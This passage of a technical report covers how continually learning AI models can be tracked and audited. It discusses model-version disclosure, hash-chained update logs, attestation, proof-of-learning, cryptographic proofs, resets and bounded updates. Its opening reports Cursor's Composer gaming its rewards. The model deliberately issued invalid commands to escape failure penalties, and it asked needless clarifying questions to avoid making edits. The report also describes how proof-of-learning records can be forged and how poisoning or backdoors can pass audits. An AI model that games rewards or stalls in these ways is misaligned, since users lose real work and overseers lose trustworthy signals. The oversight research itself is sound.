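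Cursor reports two faults, both caused by loopholes in the rewards. In one, Composer began to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Composer has to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally left sessions with invalid commands out of the training data, so issuing one avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

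In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so a single conversation might not have looked wrong. Cursor noticed because the share of responses containing edits was falling sharply across its users, and it changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't. This is plausible for broken commands, but the unnecessary questions are a weaker example, since Cursor caught them through its own monitoring of many users at once. A manufacturer could not detect the same habit this way if a device learned it privately.

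Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would need its own tests and would have fewer users who might notice a fault.

### Keyboards that learn locally and share one version

Phone keyboards trained by federated learning, such as Google's Gboard, learn on each phone, but every user gets the same merged model, which the developer can test before release. If a server averaged the two toy copies whose weights moved from 0.50 to 0.62 and 0.38, it would get 0.50 again, the model the developer had already tested. In practice the average would usually move, but the developer would still have only one new model to examine.

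This makes testing practical but reduces personalisation. A weight of 0.8 fit the first owner's data and 0.2 fit the second's, so the shared weight of 0.50 suits neither owner. A keyboard could restore some personalisation by storing a list of each owner's words, without changing the weights.

Some uncertainty remains even with a single release, because the developer can see the merged weights but, if the system works as intended, not the typing that shaped them. Anyone investigating a strange suggestion could therefore test the model but would have very little of the data behind it.

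### Linking a published test to the model in use

A common release helps an outside evaluator only if the evaluator can identify it. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) examines the public documentation of 13 companies to see whether a user could match a published safety evaluation to the system they were using. Seven of the companies develop models, and six are hosts, which run models for customers.

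The study checks whether the evaluation names the exact version that the developer tested, whether the service tells users which version is answering them, and whether the company explains which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one still covers. Suppose version 7 passed. If the service doesn't show its version, users can't tell whether version 7 is answering them. Even if it does, they can't tell whether a new content filter has made the result out of date unless the company has explained which changes matter.

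None of the 13 companies met the full standard. Four small experiments in the study also found that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the language, the service and the date. One compared different services offering DeepSeek V3, and another repeatedly sent test questions to a model over 30 days. The experiments can't show what caused the differences, because no public information links the system in use to a particular tested version.

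*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports a similar result for nine developers and seven hosts. The table shows, for some of the paper's criteria, how many of the nine developers met each one.

| What the developer does | Developers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that each refer to one fixed snapshot | 5 |
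| Lists which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the evaluated model is the one in use | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the zero. Anthropic is the one developer that names the snapshot it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots.

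General model names make it especially hard to tell which version is in use. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The same model may also differ between hosts, because they may store its weights at different numerical precision. Only one of the seven hosts discloses the precision for each model. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that ban benchmarking or could plausibly be used to discourage it.

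The two studies probably cover many of the same companies, so they aren't fully independent. One person did the original scoring for Abraham and Bucknall, though a co-author then checked the evidence. Both studies measure what companies disclose, which may not reflect how often they change their models.

Better labels may not be enough to show whether a model has changed. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its models' responses so that customers can notice changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six model names over two months. No name kept a fingerprint stable enough to identify a single system, even those that were supposed to refer to a fixed, dated snapshot. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the weights have changed, because routine software or hardware maintenance can also alter it. Auditors who relied on it would therefore get too many false alarms.

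The model host Replicate comes closer to a solution by identifying each version with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the missing link is technically possible. But the hash works because Replicate's versions stay fixed, whereas the model on a device that learns from every reading keeps changing.

Outsiders could also test hosted models regularly for changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods cost too much to use often on the many hosted services, so most updates go unmonitored.

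### Why there are few records from small devices

None of these cases involves many devices that each changed their own weights after sale. The X-15 was a single aircraft that adjusted three numbers. OpenAI and Cursor changed their models centrally, and federated keyboards combine their changes before a release.

Research on smaller devices doesn't fill the gap. Pavan and colleagues surveyed roughly 70 studies of learning methods that ran on a microcontroller or were designed to, so some of the methods may never have been used outside a laboratory. Most of the studies date from after 2023, which leaves little time for a long field trial. The survey generally excludes the larger processors found in phones and many robots, so it can't show how those behave either.

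A useful record for wearables, medical devices, industrial sensors and robots would include the weights of many units at delivery and again months later, along with results from the same tests on both versions. Average accuracy across all units would not be enough, because a few units could fail badly while the rest improved.

Failures of small devices are also less likely to become public. The X-15's failure became public because a fatal crash led to a government investigation, ChatGPT's because hundreds of millions of people were using it, and Cursor's because the company chose to publish them. When a heart-rate monitor slowly becomes less accurate, its owner may blame a loose strap or replace it without telling anyone. A lack of reported failures is therefore poor evidence that such devices stay close to the versions their manufacturers tested.

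## Tests of methods for recording and verifying updates

The developer of a hosted model can record each version it releases, but when a device learns by itself, even the manufacturer may not know what has changed unless the device keeps a record. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes mandatory logs of what a model has learned since deployment, so that investigators can work out how the model's behaviour changed. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea.

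### What an update log could hold

If a device has 100,000 one-byte weights and updates them every second, saving a 100 kB snapshot after every update would take 8.64 GB a day. The device could instead save only the weights that changed, using about 4 bytes for each: 3 for its position and 1 for its new value. It could also save the examples it learned from and leave the auditor to repeat the learning, or save only a 32-byte hash of each version.

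| What the device saves | Size per day | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Every snapshot | 8.64 GB | Test any past version |
| Changes only, if each update changes 1% of the weights | 346 MB | Rebuild and test any past version, starting from the first snapshot |
| Learning examples of 100 bytes each | 8.6 MB | See what the device learned from, and rebuild past versions if the learning is exactly repeatable |
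| Hashes | 2.8 MB | Check whether a snapshot from elsewhere is genuine |

Saving only the changes takes more space than a full snapshot once an update changes more than a quarter of the weights. Saving one snapshot a day plus all the examples and hashes looks more practical. This would take about 11.5 MB a day, or 4.2 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. A bare microcontroller with 512 kB of flash memory would fill up with hashes alone in under five hours, so it would have to send them elsewhere.

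In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues count an unused adapter as part of an agent's state, because it can change behaviour as soon as the agent loads it. A log should therefore record when a device loads an adapter as well as when it creates one. The survey's model of an agent also separates the updates the agent considers, each update's score, the evidence that each is permitted, and the update the agent finally keeps. If a log included all of these, an auditor could see whether an update had passed a safety check or had only scored well.

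Each checkpoint (a saved snapshot) should also record the version it came from and the data that changed it. Suppose adapter 12 learned from poisoned messages, and the device then built adapters 13 and 14 from it. Deleting adapter 12 would leave adapters 13 and 14 in use, and without a record that they came from it, nobody would know to check them.

### Chains of hashes

A list of separate hashes is easy to edit, because someone could replace one entry without affecting the rest. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the usual remedy to Haber and Stornetta, who linked each hash to the one before. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies this to a model that keeps learning:

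$$h_0 = \text{Hash}(W_0), \qquad h_t = \text{Hash}\big(W_t \,\Vert\, h_{t-1} \,\Vert\, \text{Hash}(B_t)\big)$$

Here $W_t$ is the set of weights after update $t$, $B_t$ is the data behind that update, and $\Vert$ means joining the pieces end to end. Altering the weights recorded for 10:00 changes the hash for 10:00 and therefore every later hash. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a similar chain for records of AI-assisted work. Each entry took tens of microseconds, and the check caught every alteration in 2,000 random trials, as the mathematics implies it should.

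However, a chain doesn't reveal whether its latest entries have been deleted. If someone deletes the last hour of the example device's log, the remaining 82,800 hashes still form a valid chain. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a partial fix, storing the chain's length and latest hash separately, but notes that a copy on the same machine is no substitute for one held elsewhere. Someone who controls the device could also rewrite an old entry and recalculate every hash after it. The device therefore needs to send its latest hash regularly to somebody who will keep it.

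Hashes are small, but calculating them takes time. In an experiment on a 110 MHz microcontroller (described below), hashing 256 kB accounted for most of a 0.65-second process. At that speed, hashing the example device's 100 kB would take about a quarter of a second. The device updates once a second, so hashing after every update would use about a quarter of its processor time. Hashing once a minute would use less than half a percent, but an auditor could then check only one version in 60.

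If an outsider received a hash at noon and a snapshot of a model's weights matches it, those weights existed by noon. The match doesn't prove that the model was safe, because a hash looks like a random number whether the model refuses dangerous requests or answers them. The auditor still has to test the snapshot. If nobody kept the snapshot and nobody can rebuild it, the auditor can't use the hash to learn how the model behaved.

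The chain also does not prove that the recorded data produced the recorded weights. *SoK* (2026), a review of federated learning for small devices, makes the same point about a system that attaches a cryptographic tag to each update. The tag shows who sent the update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not which examples the sender used or whether the sender followed the training procedure or left anything out.

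### Attestation when the weights are meant to change

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software or weights it is running. For a frozen model, a protected part of the chip can hash the model file and sign the result, and the auditor compares this hash with the approved one. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a check for on-device language models that takes less computation because it looks for hidden marks in only a few randomly chosen layers at a time. If an attacker had replaced one layer out of 32 and each check covered four, 20 checks in a row would have about a 7% chance of missing it. If a check fails, the device resets.

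On a device that learns, both checks can reject legitimate updates. The example device would produce 86,400 unfamiliar hashes a day, and an update that damaged a hidden mark could trigger a reset. The manufacturer could let the device sign each new version itself, but an attacker could then restore an old version whose signature is still valid. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested signature and hash checks on document collections for a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The checks took a median of 4.4 milliseconds, but they accepted an outdated collection and one signed with a key the publisher had revoked.

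Attesting the program that changes the weights is a more promising approach. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes such a system, SLAPP, built on a microcontroller with 256 kB of RAM. The chip has a protected area that ordinary software can't alter. When the manufacturer requests training, the protected software hashes the program and checks that the stored training data match the hash it saved earlier. It then lets the program run without interruption and signs the result. The manufacturer learns that the expected program trained on data from the device's own sensor, but never sees the data.

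The test used a network of eight neurons that forecasts electricity demand from five days of hourly readings. Training took about 3.1 seconds, and the whole exchange took 3.76 seconds. The protected software needed only 4.7 kB of RAM. In a related test on a smart meter, SLAPP detected all four simulated attacks, which tampered with the initial state, the program that collects readings, the stored data or the final result.

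This is good evidence that a cheap device can prove how it learned, at least for a tiny network that trains occasionally. Recording a single sensor reading with a proof took 0.68 seconds, so a device that did this every second would be busy with proofs two thirds of the time. SLAPP's guarantees also depend on the training program having no exploitable bugs and nobody physically tampering with the chip. SLAPP can't detect whether a genuine reading is misleading. If someone warms a temperature sensor by hand, the device will learn from that reading and produce a valid proof.

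An auditor may also want to know which weights produced a particular answer. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports a system that attaches a proof to each answer without revealing the input, which adds 0.83 milliseconds. The proof shows that the model ran correctly but does not establish that it learned correctly.

### Proof-of-learning

Unlike SLAPP, which needs special hardware, proof-of-learning relies on a detailed log and an auditor who repeats some of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with the training settings, a list of the examples used at each step and hashes of those examples. The auditor starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps and compares the result with the next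 checkpoint. If the example device saved its weights every 60 updates, the checkpoints would take up 144 MB a day.

Repeating the same training on the same kind of hardware can give slightly different weights, so the auditor can't demand an exact match. Jia and colleagues measured the difference for a small image network as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks. It was 0.001 after one repeated step and 0.955 after all 78,000 steps were repeated. The auditor therefore has to check short stretches of training and accept any result within a set tolerance.

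The tolerance creates two problems for a device that keeps learning. First, an honest device may sometimes fail a check, and its chance of passing every check shrinks as the chain grows. If each daily record had a 99.9% chance of passing, a full year of records would pass only 69% of the time. Second, because each check starts from the weights in the log, a dishonest device could stay within the tolerance at every checkpoint and still drift a long way. With 1,440 checkpoints a day, the permitted errors could add up to 1,440 times the tolerance each day, much like the small approved losses in the medical trials.

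Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that attackers can forge these records with far less work than the training takes. The attacks exploit the tolerance and the fact that the auditor checks only some updates. The team, which included most of the original designers, concluded that making the method provably secure requires a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

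A record can also name the wrong data even when the arithmetic is perfect. In the toy network from the start of this account, a weight of 0.50 rose by 0.12 after learning that an input of 2 should give 1.6. An input of 1 with a right answer of 1.7 has exactly the same effect:

$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times (1.7 - 0.5) \times 1 = 0.12$$

If two examples produce the same update, a log that swapped one for the other would pass any replay. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes this problem in real networks, where different data can produce almost identical updates. If the device had already sent out a hash of each example, it couldn't swap them later, but it could still have recorded a false example.

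### Exact replay on different hardware

Later work tried to remove the need for a tolerance. Much of the variation between runs comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different models of graphics processor split long sums in different ways, so they can produce different weights from the same training data.

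*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) tests a method in which the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases. The auditor copies those choices. The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

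For the language model, the rounding record took up about 18 to 20 MB per step. This is less than a hundredth of the estimated storage for the original proof-of-learning, but still a lot over a long run. The auditor needed very little of the record, since only about 20 rounding choices per step made any difference.

Exact replay also makes disputes easy to settle. The trainer and auditor compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a day of updates on the example device, 17 comparisons would find the first update on which they disagree, and a judge could then rerun only that update. But the auditor needs the weights and the training data, so the trainer has to trust the auditor with both.

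Exact replay may be easier on small digital devices than in data centres. The order in which whole numbers are added doesn't change the total, provided it never exceeds what the chip can store, and Hajizada and colleagues' learning runs on Loihi 2 were already identical bit for bit. On an analogue chip, read noise would force the auditor to return to accepting differences within a tolerance.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

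A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, a device could prove that it had followed its learning rule without giving an auditor its weights or its owner's data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference, because it runs for a long time and often uses randomness, and because each step depends on the one before. The table shows the reported requirements for proving a single update. The figures for ZKAudit and Kaizen come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *zkDL* (2023) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

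| System | Model | Time to prove one update | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image network, 3.5 million weights | 328 s | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 1.63 MB |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 s | Not given |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Small adapter for a language model | 16.8 s | 220 kB |

The table isn't a fair ranking because the networks and hardware differ, but it shows how far these methods are from covering continual learning. At Kaizen's speed, proving a day of training at one update per second would take 882 days. The example device's network is about a hundred times smaller, which would reduce the proving time, but its processor is far slower. The adapter system needed 23.6 GB of memory, roughly 90,000 times as much as SLAPP's microcontroller has.

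Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score instead of proving how it was trained. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a cryptographic value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the committed model's score, and the work this takes doesn't depend on how many updates the model has had. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. These times are sums of separately measured parts of the calculation, not timings of a complete audit.

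This comes closer to what an auditor wants than a hash does, because it connects a particular set of weights to a test result, but it doesn't show how the model got those weights. The commitment took another 138 to 206 seconds. A developer would need to make it only once for a frozen model, but would have to repeat it for each version to be certified if the model kept learning on a device.

Phones can already produce some proofs. In *FibRace* (2025), more than 1,400 phone models generated over 2 million proofs of general calculations. Modern phones took under 5 seconds per proof on average, but phones with less than 3 GB of RAM consistently failed. *ZK-APEX* (2025) reports a proof of a weight update on an iPhone 14 Pro Max. The update removed learned information from one block of an image model, and the proof took a few hours. None of the systems described here for proving or attesting training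 ran on a neuromorphic chip.

### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose a much simpler measurement for neuromorphic chips. Whenever a learning rule changes a synapse (a connection that stores a weight), the chip raises a one-bit flag. The weight-change ratio is the number of weights modified in a period divided by the total:

$$\text{WTR} = \frac{\Delta W_{\text{flags}}}{W_{\text{total}}}$$

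A low, steady ratio would indicate a mostly frozen model, while a sudden rise might indicate adaptation, changed conditions or tampering. An operator could restrict a device whose ratio passed a limit without copying its weights. Each reading would take only 4 bytes to store.

The trouble is that the ratio counts changes without measuring them. Suppose the example device's weights run from 0 to 255, and compare two updates:

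| Update | Weights changed | Change to each | Ratio | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | 50,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 224 |
| A few large changes | 10 | 100 | 0.0001 | 316 |

The second update has a ratio 5,000 times smaller but moves the weights further (by ordinary straight-line distance). It could also be far more dangerous if those ten weights decide whether an alarm goes off. On Loihi 2, storing one new prototype fills 1,280 of the 384,000 main weights, a ratio of 0.3%, which may be enough to make the chip mistake a cup for a bowl. With ordinary gradient descent, the ratio can instead stay close to 1 whatever the device learns, because nearly every weight can change slightly at every step.

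Measuring how much an update changes a model's weights would give an auditor part of what they need. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) reports a cryptographic proof that an update's size lies between two limits. The proof took about 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for a small image network. But two networks can have very different weights and behave identically, so an auditor would still need to test what the device does.

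It is also unclear whether any current chip can supply the ratio. Kashif and colleagues write that many neuromorphic chips can raise such flags, but they don't name one, and the only work they cite for the proposal is NeuroBench, a framework for comparing neuromorphic systems. A device with ordinary memory doesn't need flags, since its software can compare the weights with an earlier copy, though storing that copy would take another 100 kB on the example device. The ratio is therefore a reasonable low-overhead signal that something has changed, but a poor basis for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

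### Keeping a log without exposing the owner

The most informative log contains all the data the device learned from, but on-device learning is often meant to keep that data private. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes the same conflict in clinical trials and medical imaging, where inspectors may need an audit trail years later but hospitals must protect patients' health information.

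Jia and colleagues suggest that the trainer publish only hashes of private data and reveal the data itself if an auditor asks. The amount revealed depends on how often the model reuses its examples. If each pass through the data has $S$ steps and the auditor checks $Q$ stretches of $k$ steps per pass, the expected share of the data that the auditor sees after $E$ passes is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

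If each pass over the data takes 390 steps and the auditor checks one stretch of 12 steps per pass, the auditor would see about 3% of the data after one pass and 99.8% after 200. A device that learns from each reading once and then discards it would therefore expose much less of its data to the auditor than a model trained in the usual way.

Even hashes can reveal simple data. A heart rate has only about 200 plausible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The device can prevent this by adding a long random number to each reading before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until an audit. Snapshots also need protection if the weights preserve training examples, as they do on Loihi 2.

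SLAPP and zero-knowledge proofs keep the data hidden from everyone, so nobody can inspect it for poisoning. A device that had correctly learned from an attacker's messages would still produce a valid proof. An owner who wants privacy and a useful investigation might keep the examples encrypted on the device and agree to release them only after an incident.

Owners may also want to delete data later. The chain of hashes allows this because it contains only a hash of each batch, so deleting a batch leaves the chain intact. An auditor could no longer repeat the update that used the deleted batch and would have to resume from the next saved snapshot. But what the device learned from the batch would remain in the weights.

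## Tests of freezing, limiting and reversing updates

An update log can help explain a failure, but it doesn't prevent one. To prevent failures, a manufacturer can restrict when a device learns, which weights it may change and by how much. Or it can let the device learn freely and restrict what the learned model controls. The table lists the options from strictest to loosest.

| Measure | What stays as tested | What can still change | Main cost |
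|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | All the weights | None of the weights | Lost accuracy when conditions change |
| Freeze after enrolment | Parts that enrolment doesn't train | The rest, once | No later adaptation |
| Frozen feature extractor | Most of the network | A small output part | Can't learn new features |
| Periodic full resets | The model the device returns to | Any trainable weight, until the next reset | Useful learning is lost |
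| Bounded updates | A stated property or a reference file | Weights, within limits | Less room to learn |
| Testing each candidate | The test and the saved versions | Any weight, if the candidate passes | Fresh test data and space for two models |
| Fallback controller | The monitor and the fallback | The whole learner | A second controller and reliable sensors |

### Freezing all or part of a model

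With a full freeze, every earlier test result, signature and explanation still applies to the weights in use, at least on a digital chip, but the device forgoes any accuracy it could have gained by adapting. Lim and colleagues ran a vision transformer (a type of image network) on the long streams of distorted photographs. The frozen model scored 54.9%, 41.7% and 14.8% on the three difficulty levels. The adapting method with the best average scored 61.5%, 53.6% and 28.1%, which is 7 to 13 points higher. But ETA, another adapting method, scored 45.1%, 33.7% and 1.2%, below the frozen model at every level, so freezing loses accuracy only if the manufacturer would otherwise have chosen a method that works.

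A device can also learn once and then stop. In the designs of this kind that Pavan and colleagues surveyed, the device collects a fixed number of examples, trains on them once, and then only makes predictions. Memory use peaks during training. Some tiny drones learn this way to estimate a person's position, using a second sensor that supplies the right answers only during training. A voice system that learns a word from a few recordings could keep them all so that an auditor could repeat the training.

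Freezing the model after enrolment leaves the device unable to handle later changes. Sensors that recognise gestures from muscle signals have this problem because the electrodes shift between sessions. The owner could enrol again each time, but every enrolment produces a new model that nobody has tested.

In the survey's most common design, only a small part at the output learns. The frozen network before it, the feature extractor, still matches its signature, and any probe or circuit found inside it remains valid. However, most methods for tracking changing conditions, including pressure-sensor calibration, have no frozen extractor. The whole model, which is usually very small, learns from nearly raw readings.

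Freezing the extractor also makes the learning part much easier to reason about. If the output is a weighted sum of the features $h$, with weights $w$, then

$$|\Delta y| = |\Delta w \cdot h| \le \lVert \Delta w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert$$

If the device scales its features so that $\lVert h \rVert = 1$, moving the output weights by 0.05 changes the output by at most 0.05 for every input. A designer can use this limit, whereas the general bound for a 20-layer network allowed a change of about 2 million. The designer still has to restrict how far the weights move, because even a small output part can otherwise learn to give any answer its features allow. The output part also can't learn to tell two sounds apart if the frozen extractor gives both the same features.

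### Periodic resets

A device can learn freely for a while and then restore its original weights. The thermometer whose test result held for at least 40 updates could reset after every 40, and the result would stay valid as long as the correct answers didn't change. The device needs only a copy of the original weights, which can be stored in flash memory.

Full resets discard useful learning along with the errors. Lim and colleagues measured this by cycling a network through four severe distortions 20 times. All three rows use the adaptation method ROID and show accuracy in per cent.

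| Resets | First visit | Twentieth visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Full, every 1,000 steps | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| Selective, when collapse seems likely | 35.7 | 43.0 |

Lim and colleagues' selective method doesn't need the correct answers. It measures how strongly each batch of predictions concentrates on a few classes and triggers a reset when this concentration rises above its recent average. The reset restores only the layers nearest the output, and restores more of them when the rise is larger. Resets on a fixed schedule can also come at the wrong time. On a hard stream where the distortions lasted for unpredictable periods, full resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets raised it to 21.6%.

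The selective reset performs better but is worse for an auditor, because the earlier layers keep what they have learned and the device doesn't return to the model that was tested. The method also stores an average of past weights and pulls the model back towards it, so harmful behaviour could survive many resets. A full reset removes that behaviour, but it doesn't protect against a model that somebody has prepared to fail after one update, since the model could fail again after every reset.

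### Certified regions for updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, limit how far updates can move a model's weights. Before any further learning, they calculate a region around the tested weights in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. The model can then learn from any data by any method. If an update would take the weights outside the region, a final step moves them to the nearest point inside it.

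Suppose an alarm sounds when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is at least 1. With weights (1, 1), the dangerous reading (1, 1) scores 2. If each weight must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the lowest possible score for that reading is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the alarm still sounds. If an update would change the weights to (0.3, 1.2), the device stores (0.5, 1.2) instead, because the first weight is below its limit. The rejected weights would have scored 1.5 and also sounded the alarm, so the limits block some harmless updates as well as the dangerous ones.

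For a real network, the problem is to find the largest region $T$ that satisfies

$$\max_{\theta' \in T}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\theta', x_i, y_i) \le \delta$$

where $\phi$ is the error on one test example, $N$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable average error. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict $T$ to a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. They pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to find the worst output that any model in the box could give. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. An optimiser widens the box while a penalty holds the worst-case error down, and a final calculation certifies the result.

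The largest box isn't always the most useful, because the optimiser can enlarge it by freeing weights that hardly matter. In one test, a network that already recognised two handwritten digits had to learn two more without leaving its box. It reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits. The best average result was 73%, when the researchers used examples of the new digits to choose which weights to free and froze the other 82.5% of the weights. Without using those examples, the best was 39%. A manufacturer who already has such examples may not need the device to learn in the field.

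The digit network was small, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. On colour photographs, the researchers trained a larger network on the first task and then updated only its final layer. For hate speech and for sentiment in several languages, they trained a single layer on top of frozen language models. Accuracy was generally competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, but on the large models the certificates cover only updates to that one layer. The worst-case calculation becomes looser as networks get deeper, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can leave the early layers effectively frozen. The method then amounts to freezing the feature extractor and limiting changes to the output layers.

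What the guarantee is worth depends on the property and the data. If smoke alarms make up 2% of the test sounds, a model could miss all of them and still meet a 90% accuracy requirement. The number of test examples matters too. To certify an error of at most $\delta$ with confidence $1-\beta$, the worst-case error on the test examples must be no higher than

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

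To guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, a model needs a worst-case score of about 93.9% on 1,000 examples. With 100 examples, it would need 102%, which is impossible.

The guarantee also covers only the original task. The device may learn nothing useful about new conditions, and a device that never updates would satisfy it. The guarantee holds whatever data the device learns from, which is true of few other defences against poisoning. However, a backdoor could go undetected if none of the test examples contained its trigger.

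The limits take little memory when the output part is small. For 2,560 weights, with two limits per weight and 4 bytes per limit, they take about 20 kB. The device can store them in flash memory if they never change.

### In-cell learning

In August 2026 a different kind of limit appeared, based on the way developers compress models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose the available values are 0.10 apart and the file stores 0.30 for one weight. Anything between 0.25 and 0.35 would have rounded to 0.30, so the file doesn't record where in that interval the original weight was. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, use the interval to store new knowledge. Leaving a 1% margin at each end, the weight in use becomes

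$$w = 0.30 + 0.049\tanh(u)$$

where training changes only $u$. Since $\tanh(u)$ is always between −1 and 1, $w$ stays between 0.251 and 0.349. Training might move it to 0.34, and rounding would still give 0.30, exactly as in the released file. The update lives in a separate file, and deleting that file restores the release. (The real formats mostly have unevenly spaced values, but the principle is the same.)

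The method taught published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. Liu and colleagues also taught an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model six batches of 500 facts, in two separate runs. After each batch they checked all 6.9 billion weights that the method could change, and every one rounded back to its stored code. An earlier attempt had failed this check because the number format was too coarse for some blocks of weights. A controlled repeat of that attempt put 37,443 weights in the wrong rounding interval, so the researchers froze those blocks.

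The intervals fill up as the model learns. To make room, each run rounded the updated model into a new 4-bit file twice, changing about a third of the codes each time. The original released file therefore lasted two batches, and the last four checks can apply only to the files that replaced it.

The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier batch. But it learned the sixth batch only about half as well as the first, and its general abilities declined. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a text, fell by 13.7 points, and its scores on three other benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. With gentler settings, a smaller model kept all four scores within about half a point of the original's, but it remembered only a third as much as one with the standard settings.

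Liu and colleagues don't claim that a matching file means the release's validation carries over to the model in use, which they write "is a different function" from the release. This limit matters more than the 6.9 billion successful checks, because small changes to the weights can add up. If 4,096 weights each move by 0.049 in the same direction, and every input is 1, their sum changes by about 200. In one experiment, training had gone badly wrong, and the researchers moved every weight back inside its interval. The model would then have passed an audit that checked only whether the weights rounded correctly, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still about 2.1 million, compared with between 11 and 29 for the release on two collections of text.

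The method does preserve an exact reference point and a clean way to return to it. A personal adapter stored beside a frozen model also offers both, yet adapters can badly weaken refusals. Liu and colleagues measured benchmark scores during some sequences but never used them to block or reverse an update. They also haven't yet shown that the method suits small devices. The 8-billion-weight run took 7.3 hours on one desktop graphics card, and their tests expanded the weights to full size, which loses the memory savings of 4-bit storage.

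### Testing a candidate and going back

A device can keep using its old model unchanged while a copy learns. Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, built such a system for models of a few kilobytes. The copy replaces the model in use only if it scores strictly higher on recent examples that neither model has trained on. Otherwise, the operator can discard it. The system keeps earlier versions for rollback and warns when the current model's score falls well below its score at adoption. In one set of simulations, the system rejected untrained copies in all five runs.

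This is the only measure in the table that directly tests whether an update has helped. The result depends on the test examples. Suppose half of them date from before a change in conditions and half from after it. The old model scores 90% and 50% on the two halves, and the new one scores 50% and 90%. Both average 70%, so a gate that requires improvement would never approve the new model. Xie avoids this by allowing the gate to test models on recent examples only, but it can then approve a model that can no longer handle the old conditions.

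Small tests also let some bad updates through. If a model is right 90% of the time and its replacement 89%, the replacement has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring higher on 100 examples, assuming the two make unrelated mistakes. A device that tries a new candidate every hour will often accept a worse model. Retesting on fresh examples would catch many of these bad updates, if the device had enough examples.

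Xie acknowledges that whoever supplies the test examples is the root of trust. An operator could teach the model something false, add matching test examples and get the update approved. The system also lets an operator restore an old version without testing it again, which is convenient in an emergency but could be used by an attacker too. Rollback restores only the weights, so it cannot undo a wrong reading the device has already given a patient.

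### Handing over to a simpler controller

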